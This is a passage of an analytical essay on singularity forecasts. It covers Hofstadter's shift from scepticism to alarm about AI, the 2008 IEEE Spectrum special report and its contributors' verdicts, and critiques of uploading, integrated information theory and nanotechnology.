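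Hofstadter also found it odd that McGinn, reviewing the books in the *New York Times*, doubted their claims about consciousness but essentially accepted their technical claims at face value. A philosopher of mind is much better placed to judge an argument about consciousness than a forecast of computing power or brain scanning. The books had therefore received one of the most prominent reviews in the country without anyone checking the parts that a scientist or engineer could check.

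This is a good reason to examine the forecasts, but it does little to support them, since Kurzweil won his medal for machines that already worked. Hanson and Sandberg had already criticised Moravec's reasoning in 1998, but in a transhumanist journal that few sceptical scientists were likely to read. Holland and Koza had also given their objections at Hofstadter's own symposium, but they left no published version of what they said.

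Hofstadter repeated his complaint in person at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, names itself, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the conference's founders in *Singularity Summit*. All three took the singularity seriously, while Hofstadter spoke as a sceptic. Kurzweil was the lead speaker and Hofstadter came second.

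Two bloggers wrote short accounts of the talk. One, who was unsure of the year, wrote in *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* that Hofstadter doubted the short timescales, immortality, time travel and "hockey-sticks", meaning curves that suddenly shoot upwards. But Hofstadter was also concerned that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor found serious arguments against them. The other blogger, who attended the summit, wrote in *Is the singularity near?* that Hofstadter's best point was the need for much more rigorous discussion, and called him one of the "less hostile skeptics".

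Another talk on the programme was an example of what bothered him. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, described Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a desert race for robots the year before. Thrun was among the people best qualified to say how far robots were from Moravec's timetable, but he talked about the progress already made and said little about the singularity itself. He may have thought that a working car was more informative than an opinion about the distant future.

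The silence of scientists has a less damaging explanation. Holland had argued that long-range predictions are unreliable without a strong theory behind them, but a forecast without a theory is also hard to refute. A critic can show that a curve may bend, as many do, but can't prove that it will. Scientists rarely publish papers that conclude only that nobody knows. Their failure to refute the forecasts was therefore weak evidence for them.

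In a 2007 interview with Greg Ross for *American Scientist*, Hofstadter called the books an intimate mixture of good ideas and rubbish, as if somebody had blended good food with dog excrement. He found it difficult to separate the two because the authors were clever people. This fits his request for rigorous discussion, because a reader who accepts or rejects such a book whole will get something wrong.

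### Glad that it was far off

He was more personal in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008), conducted in September 2007 for a Hebrew online magazine and published in English in June 2008. Asked whether thirty years of slow progress in artificial intelligence had disappointed him, he answered that he would have been extremely upset by fast progress, which would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He enjoyed laughing at the inflexibility of the programs he designed with his doctoral students, because it reminded him how subtle the mind was.

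Hofstadter thought people had the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" the wrong way round. Kurzweil seemed an optimist because he expected intelligent machines soon, but Hofstadter regarded that expectation as a deeply pessimistic view of human beings.

Hofstadter was much closer to Kurzweil than to Searle on whether such machines were possible. He used "soul" for a person's inner "I", without religious meaning. He held that a soul is a pattern and exists wherever that pattern exists in fine enough detail. He rejected Searle's talk of "mere simulation" because he thought a simulated mind differs from a real one only in degree. He also thought traces of Chopin's soul survive in people who know his music well.

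It follows that a sufficiently detailed upload would be the person, or at least very largely so. Hofstadter did not dispute this, but he objected to how easy Kurzweil made uploading sound. As Hofstadter described the scenario, trillions of tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and report its wiring, and a computer would then run the result. Nobody would need to understand how the mind works, and he found it ironic that a forecast about intelligent machines would make cognitive science unnecessary.

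This is a fair description of copying one person's brain, but Kurzweil's plan to model each brain region would require some understanding. Stent's doubt about missing data is a stronger objection to the copying scenario.

Hofstadter also thought that Kurzweil was terrified of death and that this clouded his scientific judgement. It may have, but Kurzweil's forecasts could still be right. The same objection applies to Hofstadter, who had just told his interviewers that an early success for artificial intelligence would make him lose respect for humanity. He therefore had a strong reason to hope that it was far away.

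When asked for a date, Hofstadter answered, "Centuries, at least. But I don't know." He added that he was no futurologist. His main evidence was the rigidity of computers at the time. That was evidence about the programs he knew, including those from his own laboratory, and he had no way to calculate how long better ones would take.

Hofstadter would not want uploading even if it worked. He found the vision "repugnant", called the wish to live forever selfish, and thought the new world would mean the end of human life as we know it. The charge of selfishness is hard to defend in general, since someone might want the technology to save other people. His objection to the end of human life doesn't depend on motives, and a person can share it while accepting that the machines would be conscious, because they can still mourn the people the machines replace.

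### The reversal

Hofstadter continued to dismiss artificial intelligence in public for another fifteen years, although he was already worried in private. At a 2014 meeting at Google, which Mitchell also attended, he told the company's engineers that he was terrified. He feared mainly that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, and that what he most valued in humanity would turn out to be a bag of tricks. He was less afraid that machines would turn on people.

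As late as June 2022, he wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words. He and a colleague had asked it nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, and it had given a date. The test was reasonable, because someone who understood the question would have objected to it, but it covered only one model. GPT-4 came out nine months later and handled at least some of the same questions.

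Hofstadter expressed a very different view in a June 2023 interview with Kim, *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on the state of AI today* (Kim, 2023), saying that his whole system of beliefs was collapsing. Around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program, and he had thought it would take hundreds of years to make such rigid machines behave fluidly. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, and began to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry.

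Hofstadter said the new systems still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people, but that they might very soon be far more intelligent. Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He said people might become as insignificant beside the machines as cockroaches are beside people. He thought about it practically all the time, and it depressed him.

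Hofstadter did not remember his earlier position quite accurately. He told Kim that he had never imagined computers rivalling human intelligence, although he had seen no reason in principle why they couldn't. But his 1993 essay was about machines that would succeed us. He had imagined them five centuries away, too far off to frighten him.

Hofstadter was especially surprised that a language model such as GPT-4 passes its input through many layers of artificial neurons in one direction only. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, he had argued that a self arises from a loop, when a brain's picture of the world comes to include the brain itself. He had not expected deep thinking from a network without loops, and told Kim that this showed he was naive.

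Hofstadter may have conceded too much. A language model produces one word, or part of a word, at a time, then adds it to its input and runs through its layers again, so each step draws on what it has already written. If that counts as the right kind of loop, his theory may still hold. If it doesn't, either the models lack something important or much thinking can happen without a self, and we can't tell which from the models' answers alone.

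That July, Hofstadter responded in *The Atlantic* to a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice, which a reader had sent him. In the passage quoted in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he calls the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. Some readers found this hard to reconcile with what he had told Kim. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can produce fakes today and surpass its makers later, but he emphasised the fakery in *The Atlantic* and the danger when speaking to Kim.

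His opinion of whether machine successors would be good also shifted slightly. He told Kim that a handover might be all right if it took hundreds of years. In 2007 he had objected to humans being replaced by machines at all, whereas in 2023 much of his distress was about the speed. So his value judgement depended partly on his forecast, though he usually kept the two separate.

### From 2493 to 2033

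In June 2025, Horgan asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still frightened him. Hofstadter said that it did, as did all of current AI and its seemingly unstoppable momentum. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator because it is fun. He called the singularity "very possible" and said he couldn't give a time frame. But he wondered whether he should change the title of his old essay again, to "Who will be we, in 2033?"

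The years 2043 and 2053 would also have rhymed, but he chose the earliest year still in the future. Since he had just declined to give a time frame, the new title is better evidence of his alarm than of a forecast for 2033.

His reversal deserves some weight because he didn't want it. He had spent decades hoping that the mind was too deep for machines, so he had a strong reason to explain away what they could do, and for a long time he did. He changed his mind after programs did several things that he had expected to require something close to a human mind. His old argument from the rigidity of computers had failed in those cases.

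It gives much less support to the new dates. Neither "centuries" nor "five years" came from a calculation, and Hofstadter was never a specialist in the neural networks that changed his mind. Fear can also distort a forecast, as he had said of Kurzweil. Mitchell had heard his worries first-hand since at least 2014 and didn't come to share them. In July 2023, within weeks of his interview with Kim, she argued in *Science* that models' high test scores could be misleading, because the answers might have been in the training data or the models might have used shortcuts that required no understanding.

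## The 2008 IEEE Spectrum report: the editors and the short verdicts

*IEEE Spectrum* asked ten well-known people for short verdicts to run beside the longer essays in its June 2008 special report. Hofstadter was one of them, and his two-sentence answer was much the same as the one he gave in an interview that came out in English that month, where he put a singularity centuries away.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers sends *Spectrum* to its members, of whom there were more than 350,000 at the time. Many of them designed chips, wrote software or built robots, which was work the forecasts depended on. The institute also publishes research journals and sets technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi, and this gave its magazine some authority among engineers. Outsiders read it too. *The singularity*, a post on Jason Kottke's weblog, ranked it with *The New Yorker*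 and *Wired*. But journalists edit *Spectrum*, and its articles aren't peer reviewed as those in the institute's journals are. The special report gave the opinions of a few editors and their guests, and the institute took no position.

### How the editors chose their authors

The editors' announcement appeared on 16 May in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008). They had invited articles from "half a dozen people" who, with a few exceptions, were "not on record as either embracing or rejecting singularity dogma". But the editors themselves passed judgement by writing of "dogma", "fervent believers" and the singularity "in all its loopy glory". They also promised a chart by Paul Wallich of the movement's "true believers, atheists, and agnostics", which readers could download as a poster, according to *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter.

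The magazine's introduction names nine outside authors, and four of them were exceptions, which is more than "a few" suggests. Vernor Vinge was plainly on record, since his 1993 essay had started the movement. The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT had given a keynote at the Singularity Summit the year before, as IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* describes. Robin Hanson had published a commentary on Moravec's argument in 1998. The science writer John Horgan had written a book on how the mind resists explanation, so the editors could guess what he would say.

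The announcement also overstated some of the scepticism. Its one-line summary of an essay by the physicist Richard Jones was that tiny robots able to fix all our bodily flaws "violate the laws of physics". In the passages that the blogger Peggy (2008) quoted in *The Singularity*, Jones makes the milder claim that such robots are a very long way off, and further off than their designers think.

Kurzweil, the magazine's main target, got a joint profile with Neil Gershenfeld of MIT instead of an essay. McGinn had reviewed the two men's books together in 1999. The editors gave Vinge the last word, and he answered the critics.

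### Zorpette's introduction

Glenn Zorpette, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, opened the report with *Waiting for the Rapture*. The title refers to the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful into heaven near the end of the world. Zorpette argued that people in every age have longed to escape death, and that many "singularitarians" hope to do so by uploading their minds.

He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He followed this appeal to common opinion with reasons. He distrusted the forecasters' "gaping, take-my-word-for-it extrapolations" and thought they had a poor grasp of neuroscience, physiology and philosophy. Above all, he noticed that they dated the great advances just early enough to save their own lives.

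Zorpette also blamed the science press for respectful and credulous articles. He wrote that editors who would be ashamed to print stories about UFOs ran stories about uploading because the forecasters had impressive achievements, usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology. Hofstadter had made a similar complaint about McGinn's review. The criticism is fair about copying brains but less fair about computing, where both men were experts.

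Zorpette conceded that computers would become "stupendously powerful" and that electronics would fuse with biology. He called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer, a comparison Kurzweil would have accepted and Searle would have rejected. He also thought a machine would one day be conscious: "It's a matter of time." But he disagreed with the timetable. Someone obsessed with mortality, he wrote, has no use for a conscious computer 400 years from now and wants one within 25. He believed the shorter timetable grossly overestimated the speed of progress, but he offered no estimate of his own, and the 400 years were only an illustration.

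Zorpette's explanation of why people believe the forecast does not show that it is false. People who want something to happen are sometimes right that it will. The explanation does affect how much weight to give their word, as a standard rule of probability shows:

odds after hearing the forecast = odds before × P(they forecast it if true) / P(they forecast it if false)

Suppose a reader gives some event a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster predicts such events 80 per cent of the time when they are going to happen and 20 per cent of the time when they aren't. The forecaster's prediction multiplies the odds by four, which raises the reader's estimate to about 31 per cent. If wishful thinking leads the forecaster to predict the event 80 per cent of the time either way, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. At most, a motive makes the forecast worthless as evidence, which is no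 reason to lower the estimate below 10 per cent.

Kurzweil had also published his calculation, which gives the same date whether or not the person doing it fears death. Joy dreaded the outcome and still expected sufficient hardware by 2030. Kurzweil's wishes could have influenced his choice of assumptions, such as the doubling time of ten or eleven months behind some of his replies. A critic would need to examine the assumptions to show such an influence, and Zorpette left that to his contributors.

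### Ten short verdicts

The table follows Andy Ross's abridgement of IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), which reproduces much of the report on his website. The 70-year horizon comes from Peggy, who listed the same ten people and wrote that only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected a singularity within that time.

| Respondent | Field | Will it happen? | When? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
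| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive science | It might | Probably not for a couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are far more complex than believers think |
| Jeff Hawkins | Handheld computers; software modelled on the cortex | No runaway growth | Never | Exponential growth uses up resources; intelligence needs experience and training |
| John Casti | Simulation of social systems | Yes | Within 70 years | The idea is scientifically and philosophically sound |
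| T. J. Rodgers | Chip manufacturing | No | Gave no date | We would have seen one by now |
| Eric Hahn | Software and investment | Yes | Within 70 years | None; he thought better health and education would matter more |
| Gordon Bell | Computer design | Broadly yes | Gave no date | None; he had trouble seeing the specific steps |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology of language | No reason to think so | Gave no date | Imagining a future is no evidence for it; processing power doesn't solve every problem |
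| Gordon Moore | Chip manufacturing | Unlikely | Not for a long time | People have hands and bodies as well as intellects |
| Jim Fruchterman | Text recognition; social enterprise | Plausible | Within 70 years | None; he expected a major shift in the rate of technical change |
| Esther Dyson | Technology investment | Interested in a biological one | Gave no date | It will come from biology rather than machines |

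The respondents understood the singularity in different ways. Casti meant the end of human supremacy and the arrival of a new species, while Fruchterman meant only that technology would start to change much faster. Hawkins said "never" to a runaway in which intelligent machines rapidly design better ones, but he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. Moravec could have counted that expectation as support for most of his forecast.

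Hawkins's point about resources is sound, since nothing can grow exponentially for ever. A Slashdot user called Goaway made a related point with numbers, in the comments on a post by jbcarr83 (2008), *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*. Suppose that people build a machine twice as intelligent as themselves, and that it builds one 2.5 times as intelligent as they are, which builds one at 2.75. If each improvement is half the size of the last, generation n has

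I(n) = 3 − 2^(1−n)

times human intelligence. Every generation is better than the one before, and none ever reaches three. This refutes anyone who thinks that machines designing better machines must lead to unlimited intelligence. But neither Goaway nor Hawkins could say where the limit lies. If growth stopped at a thousand times the human level, it would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, and people would still be unable to predict or control what followed.

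Moore's answer attracts attention because Kurzweil and Moravec had both built on Moore's law. He knew better than almost anyone how long transistors might keep shrinking, but his doubt was about whether machines could match the human body, and he admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way." He allowed that machines might exceed people intellectually, which might be enough to bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense.

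Pinker gave the sharpest answer, listing futuristic fantasies from his childhood that had never arrived, such as domed cities and nuclear-powered cars. A list of failures proves little without a list of successes, which would include the desktop computer. Rothstein told of an MIT panel that saw no use for one. Pinker made a stronger argument when he wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Holland had said much the same at Stanford, with more explanation.

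Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he thought we would have seen by now if it existed. The comparison fails because older civilisations could have had billions of years to reach us, while nobody claimed a singularity was due before 2008.

Bell basically accepted the idea but could not identify the transitions that would carry exponential growth from one stage to the next. Brown and Duguid had criticised futurists for skipping over the same gap. Fruchterman, like Kurzweil a pioneer of machines that read print, warned that futurists are much better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's law than changes in human society.

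Seven of the ten were known for founding companies, designing computers or investing in technology, and could judge whether an industry would deliver what it promised. Only Hofstadter, Pinker and Hawkins had studied how the mind works, and all three doubted that a singularity would happen on the forecast dates. Three people are too few to show that experts on the mind were more sceptical than engineers.

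### Brooks's gradual singularity

Brooks's work was the closest to what the forecasts described. He built humanoid robots at MIT and was chief technical officer of iRobot, which made the best-known robot vacuum cleaner, the kind of product Moravec had expected to come first in a series of increasingly capable robots. His essay "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot" began from a premise he shared with Moravec, that people are machines made of biomolecules and that, if we learn the rules that govern a brain, nothing in principle prevents us from reproducing them in silicon and steel. He believed the result would have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness.

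He parted from Kurzweil over how this would happen. In IEEE Spectrum, as in his summit talk, he described the singularity as "a period, not an event". Machines would become a little more intelligent with each generation, pushed along by ordinary economic and social forces, and he strongly suspected that none would match a person before 2030. He named four abilities that any true general intelligence would need:

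- the object recognition of a two-year-old child
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Researchers can test these abilities one at a time, which makes the list more useful than the Turing test for measuring partial progress. The list also covers recognising objects and using hands, which the Turing test leaves out because the program only exchanges typed messages.

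Brooks thought it might take ten years or a hundred to build a machine with all four. Counting from 2008, that range runs from 2018 to 2108 and includes both Kurzweil's 2029 and Moravec's 2040. It is wide because he wasn't sure that more computing power and engineering would be enough. Some essential part of intelligence might not be computation, in which case researchers would need a new conceptual framework, and no one can predict when they would find it. He was more confident about bodies, and expected humanoid robots with agile legs and dexterous hands by the middle of the century.

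Brooks expected people to change along with their machines, so he was not afraid of a takeover. People would add sensors and prosthetics to their bodies, robots would acquire artificial organic parts, and there would be no separate "us" for the machines to take over from. This is one possible reply to Hofstadter's question "Who will be 'we'?" Brooks added that people would always stay ahead of the machines, since they would put each new technology into their own heads.

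That last claim is the weakest in the essay. An engineer can replace a computer's processor in an afternoon, while a brain implant requires surgery, years of trials and a patient who can pay for it. The brain itself also stays as slow as it was. For Brooks to be right, implants would have to improve about as fast as separate machines, and he gave no reason to expect that.

Brooks was much more doubtful about uploading. In a later essay, he told anyone relying on it to "hold off on dying for another couple of centuries" and referred readers to the 2008 report for his views on the singularity.

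### Vinge's signs

Vinge wrote the closing essay, "Signs of the Singularity". In 1993 he had said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and in the essay he stood by the later date, barring a catastrophe. He reaffirmed it in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

Vinge described five routes, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists. People might create superhuman artificial intelligence, increase their own intelligence through links to computers, or improve the brain by biomedical means. Humanity, with its networks and databases, might come to amount to a superhuman being, or the world's embedded microprocessors might do so without us. He called this last possibility "Digital Gaia".

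Brooks expected a long transition, but Vinge thought a very fast one more likely. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, a research group tries variations on its theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Vinge compared this to Slammer, a self-copying program that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and to early humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. Slammer shows how quickly a finished program can spread, but it did not improve itself as it spread. The rise of humans is a better comparison for the scale of the change, but it took many thousands of years, so it is not evidence that such a change could happen within hours.

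Vinge agreed with critics that using trends for outright forecasting is "asking for embarrassment". He saw hardware progress as making a singularity possible, and said Moravec was perhaps the first to connect it numerically with artificial intelligence. In 1988 Moravec had projected that hardware for roughly human performance would exist by 2010, and by his measure it already existed when the report appeared. Within weeks, engineers announced that the supercomputer Roadrunner had passed 10^15 calculations a second, ten times Moravec's later estimate for the brain, but nobody had a program that could use it to think like a person.

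So the signs that mattered most to Vinge's case concerned software. As long as programmers could put faster chips to good use, customers would keep paying for them, and Moore's law could continue. Vinge had earlier described what failure would look like. Large software projects would keep collapsing, and demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law. He suggested, half as a joke, a rule under which this would happen:

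S = k × log₂ H

Here H is the effectiveness of the hardware, S is the best that software can achieve with it, and k is a constant. Each time H doubles, S rises by only k, so exponential progress in chips produces linear progress in what computers can do. Holland had made a similar argument at Stanford without a formula.

Vinge said another possible "showstopper" for the artificial route was Brooks's suggestion that thought may not be computation, but added that research towards a singularity covers much more than formal computation. On the positive side, he proposed watching a shoreline, using Hanson's image of the tasks only people can do as land surrounded by rising water. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 1900s it had shrunk to a group of islands. Vinge wanted to know whether any of them was safe from the water.

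These are observable signs, which most forecasts of the time lacked. But Vinge's forecast is hard to refute because it allows five routes. He admitted that if the internet route succeeded, people might still argue over whether anything had happened. The best test of his 2030 date is the artificial intelligence route, which Kurzweil and Moravec also forecast.

### Counting the positions

Readers in 2008 disagreed about which side the report took. On Slashdot, jbcarr83 wrote that most of the articles took the view that the singularity would happen. The blog post *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008) found "a great deal of skepticism" among the authors, mostly about immortality, uploading and runaway machines.

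The table counts who expected a singularity on roughly the forecast timescale. It leaves out Wallich, who drew the chart, and Tekla Perry, who wrote the profile of Kurzweil and Gershenfeld.

| | For | Against | Undecided or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, articles and profile | Vinge, Kurzweil, Gershenfeld, Hanson | Zorpette, Horgan, Koch, Tononi, Jones, Nordmann, Arnold | Brooks, Adee |
| Short verdicts | Casti, Hahn, Fruchterman, Bell | Hofstadter, Hawkins, Rodgers, Pinker, Moore | Dyson |
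| Total | 8 | 12 | 3 |

Several of these placements are open to argument. Bell gave no date. Hanson described what would follow if machines of human intellect became cheap, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he estimated that even the quickest route to machines as capable as the brain would take about a century. Bill Arnold, a semiconductor researcher, is among the sceptics because Zorpette introduced him as someone who would explain where the visions were short-sighted. The journalist Sally Adee reported on efforts to map the brain without taking a side. Moving Hanson to the undecided column would make the result twelve to seven, and moving the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi there instead would make it ten to eight.

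The sceptics therefore had only a modest majority, and few were as dismissive as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. The subtitle of his *Singular Simplicity* (2008) calls the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

At least five of the twelve sceptics, however, thought that people could eventually build a conscious or highly intelligent machine. When Koch and Tononi (2008) asked whether anyone would ever create consciousness artificially, they answered, "We think it will—eventually." Zorpette agreed with them, Hawkins expected machines to surpass us in intelligence, and Hofstadter allowed that a singularity might happen someday. Brooks and most of the supporters also thought such machines were possible, so jbcarr83's impression is understandable.

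The contributors were most sceptical about escaping death. Kurzweil hoped to live long enough to benefit, and no other contributor is known to have defended that hope in the report. Zorpette and Horgan ridiculed it, and by Zorpette's account Koch, Tononi and Brooks all doubted that uploading would come in time for anyone now alive. The report deserves its reputation for scepticism about escaping death, but its reputation for scepticism about machine intelligence rests largely on Zorpette's introduction, which was harsher than many of the contributions that followed.

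## The arguments in the IEEE Spectrum report

Five of the longer essays made detailed arguments about different parts of the forecast. John Horgan and Richard Jones doubted the methods that uploading would need. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi asked what would make a machine conscious. Alfred Nordmann criticised the use of growth curves, and Robin Hanson argued from economic history that an enormous change could come suddenly. Because the essays addressed different parts, refuting one part of the forecast may not refute the others.

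### The neural code

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses that are all much alike, so any message must lie in their pattern. The neural code is the set of rules that connects these patterns to what a person sees, remembers or decides. In "The Consciousness Conundrum", Horgan argued that neuroscientists do not know the code, and that nobody will be able to copy a mind into a computer until they do.

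In the 1920s, the physiologist Edgar Adrian discovered part of the neural code when he found that the nerve from a muscle fires faster as the load on the muscle grows. But the timing of the pulses may matter as well as their number. Suppose a tenth of a second contains ten slots, each with or without a pulse. The neuron can send 11 different messages if only the number of pulses counts, but 2^10, or 1,024, if their positions matter too. Even with a perfect recording, an engineer would still have to find out which code the brain uses, and different regions may use different ones.

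Kurzweil had told Searle that implants already treat deafness, and these do work without the full code. An implant in the inner ear stimulates the auditory nerve crudely, and over some months the patient learns to hear speech from this signal. But the patient's brain does most of the decoding, and an upload would have no brain to do it.

Hanson gave a better reply in *Economics Of The Singularity*, in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum. He proposed to "put aside the attempt to understand the mind" and copy the brain instead. Scanners would record the type and position of every part of every neuron. Researchers would work out how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer would simulate all the parts together. If the models and the scan were accurate enough, the simulation would behave like the original brain, even if nobody understood what any of the signals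 meant.

Hanson thought the hardware and the scans would be ready in a few decades, but that the models of the brain's parts might take longer. As evidence of progress, he cited a 2004 simulation in Stockholm of 8 million neurons and 4 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, or 12,500 times as many. Reaching that number would take fewer than 14 doublings, or about 20 years at one doubling every 18 months, so the number of neurons was not the main obstacle.

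The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives more reason for doubt. Koch and Tononi (2008) pointed out in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* that it has only 302 nerve cells, and that scientists had published a map of its roughly 6,000 chemical synapses in 1986. More than twenty years later, nobody had a working model of this nervous system. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strong each connection is or how each cell behaves. Hanson's plan includes measuring both, so this failure doesn't refute it. But if researchers had not yet managed these measurements for 302 cells, his remark that there was "no reason to expect the other types to be harder" was optimistic.

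In *The slow road to digital matter*, a page on his weblog Soft Machines, Jones disputed the assumption that someone copying a brain would know which details matter. Engineers can simulate a microprocessor as ones and zeros because its designers kept the logic separate from the physics of individual atoms. The brain evolved without any pressure to keep the two separate. Jones thought the brain's basic unit of computation was the molecule, which would make estimates based on counting neurons too low by many orders of magnitude. A copy that went on learning would also need an accurate model of how the brain's molecules and connections change with experience. Whether a working copy needs all this detail is an open question. If it doesn't, Hanson's plan becomes far easier.

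These difficulties would not stop a machine that thinks in some other way. Deep Blue beat Kasparov although nobody had decoded a grandmaster's neurons, and Moravec planned to write programs for robots and improve them as the robots worked. The difficulties mattered more for Kurzweil's forecast, because he expected to get his software from the brain. But he could copy the brain's general layout without copying its code. Koch and Tononi described vision systems by Tomaso Poggio of MIT that learned to sort photographs using layers of neuron-like elements. These systems rivalled the best machine vision of the day, but performed worse when the setting changed from cloudy New England to sunny California.

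Horgan could answer that no other route had produced a mind by 2008 either. Holland makes this point about software, and it is a reason to doubt all the forecast dates. The neural code argument is a strong one against uploading within a few decades and against Kurzweil's plan to model the whole brain by 2029, but it gives little reason to doubt that machines could become intelligent without a copied brain.

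### Consciousness and integrated information

Koch and Tononi were among the few neuroscientists who had spent much of their careers studying consciousness. They believed that consciousness depends only on natural laws, so a machine could in principle be conscious, and they tried to describe what it would need to be so.

Koch and Tononi first ruled out several abilities as requirements for consciousness. People dream vividly while almost cut off from their surroundings, so consciousness does not require sensing or acting on the world. It does not require forming new long-term memories either, since a patient known as H.M. lost that ability after an operation in 1953 and was plainly still conscious. Koch and Tononi used similar cases to rule out emotion, attention, self-reflection and language. They also argued that having a large number of active neurons isn't enough for consciousness, because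 the cerebellum, at the base of the brain, has more neurons than any other part, yet widespread damage to it leaves consciousness intact.

These cases are good evidence about adults who already have a working cortex, but weaker evidence about how to build a conscious machine, because H.M. had a normal memory while growing up. Koch and Tononi acknowledged this gap for sensing and acting, and left open whether consciousness needs them in early childhood to develop.

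They argued that only integrated information remained. A system generates information when it enters one of many possible states and so rules out the rest. A light sensor that registers only "light" or "dark" rules out one alternative. A person who sees a dark screen also rules out a red screen, the Statue of Liberty and everything else a person could see. But having many possible states is not enough for consciousness. A camera with a million such sensors can record 2^1,000,000 patterns, and nobody thinks it is conscious. As Zimmer (2010) explained, you could cut the camera's grid of sensors in half and the two halves would still take the same picture.

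Two small devices show how to put a number on this. Each has two switches, which can be on or off. In device A, each switch keeps its own setting from one moment to the next. In device B, each switch takes the setting that the other one had a moment ago. In both devices, the present settings of the pair reveal exactly which of four states the pair was in before, which is 2 bits of information. The devices differ when you examine each switch alone. In A, a switch's present setting reveals its own previous setting, which is 1 bit. In B, it reveals nothing about its own previous setting, because it came from the other switch. Integrated information, written Φ, is what the whole provides beyond its parts:

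Φ = information from the whole − information from the parts taken separately

Device A: 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

Device B: 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

Device A resembles the camera, and device B is integrated. This calculation is simplified. A larger system can be divided in many ways, and the theory uses the division that loses the least information. A system of 302 elements can be divided in two in about 4 × 10^90 ways, so nobody could calculate Φ even for the worm by trying them all.

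Koch and Tononi therefore proposed a practical test in which a machine would briefly describe a picture and a human judge would compare its answers with a person's. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*. A person sees at once that a man is robbing a shop, probably a liquor store because of the bottles, and that the other man has raised his hands because of the gun. A program that only labels "man", "gun" and "building" would miss this. A program with a rule that a gun plus a frightened customer means a robbery might raise the alarm when a five-year-old walked in with a toy pistol. To pass, the machine would have to do as well as a person on any scene. In Scientific American's *Testing for Consciousness in Machines*, Koch and Tononi later suggested asking the machine what is wrong with a picture.

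The test is a good measure of scene understanding, and it is harder to pass with a list of prepared rules than a short typed conversation is. Its connection with consciousness is much less clear. The weblog Conscious Entities (2008) accepted that the test would be effective but questioned its link with integrated information. The test measures performance, whereas Φ depends on how the parts of the machine affect one another. In later versions of the theory, a network whose signals travel only one way has a Φ of zero, however well it describes pictures. A machine could therefore pass the test without being conscious, according to the theory behind it. Failing the test is also weak evidence that something isn't conscious, since Koch and Tononi regarded infants and mice as conscious, and neither could pass it.

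The theory itself has serious critics. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, complained that popular articles about it, including the one in *Spectrum*, leave out the definition of integrated information (Φ). He mainly objected that a simple, regular circuit that does nothing intelligent could have a higher Φ than a brain if it has enough suitably connected parts. Tononi accepted that such a circuit would be conscious, but most people will take that implication as a reason to doubt the theory.

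If the theory is right, it supports Kurzweil only in part. It agrees with him that a machine can be conscious, and Scientific American's *A Test for Consciousness* adds that computers with sufficiently complex connections would reach high levels of integrated information. But those connections have to exist in the hardware. An upload on ordinary chips might answer every question as the dead person would have and still have no experience, because the chips are not wired like the brain they simulate. Searle had reached a similar conclusion about programs by a different argument, and neither argument counts against the forecasts of machine intelligence.

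### Machines in the bloodstream

The tiny robots that Kurzweil wanted to send through the brain's blood vessels would also repair the body. They would need molecular nanotechnology, which Jones described in the opening of *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* as "the reduction of all material things to the status of software".

Supporters of the idea argued that because cells already contain motors and assembly machines made from soft proteins, which arose without a designer, engineers with stiff materials such as diamond should do better. In the extracts that the Foresight Institute published, Jones replies that this argument ignores the conditions inside a cell, which are so different from those in a workshop that an engineer's intuition about gears and motors is unreliable.

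Water would act like molasses on such a machine. A ship coasts when its engine stops because its momentum is large compared with the drag of the water. A robot one micrometre across (a thousandth of a millimetre), swimming at 30 micrometres a second, would coast for about two trillionths of a metre, far less than the width of an atom. Designers would have to allow for this, but it does not rule out swimming, since bacteria of about this size swim well.

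Brownian motion, the random jostling that comes from the constant impact of molecules, is more troublesome. It makes every small part tremble, and the typical size of the tremble is:

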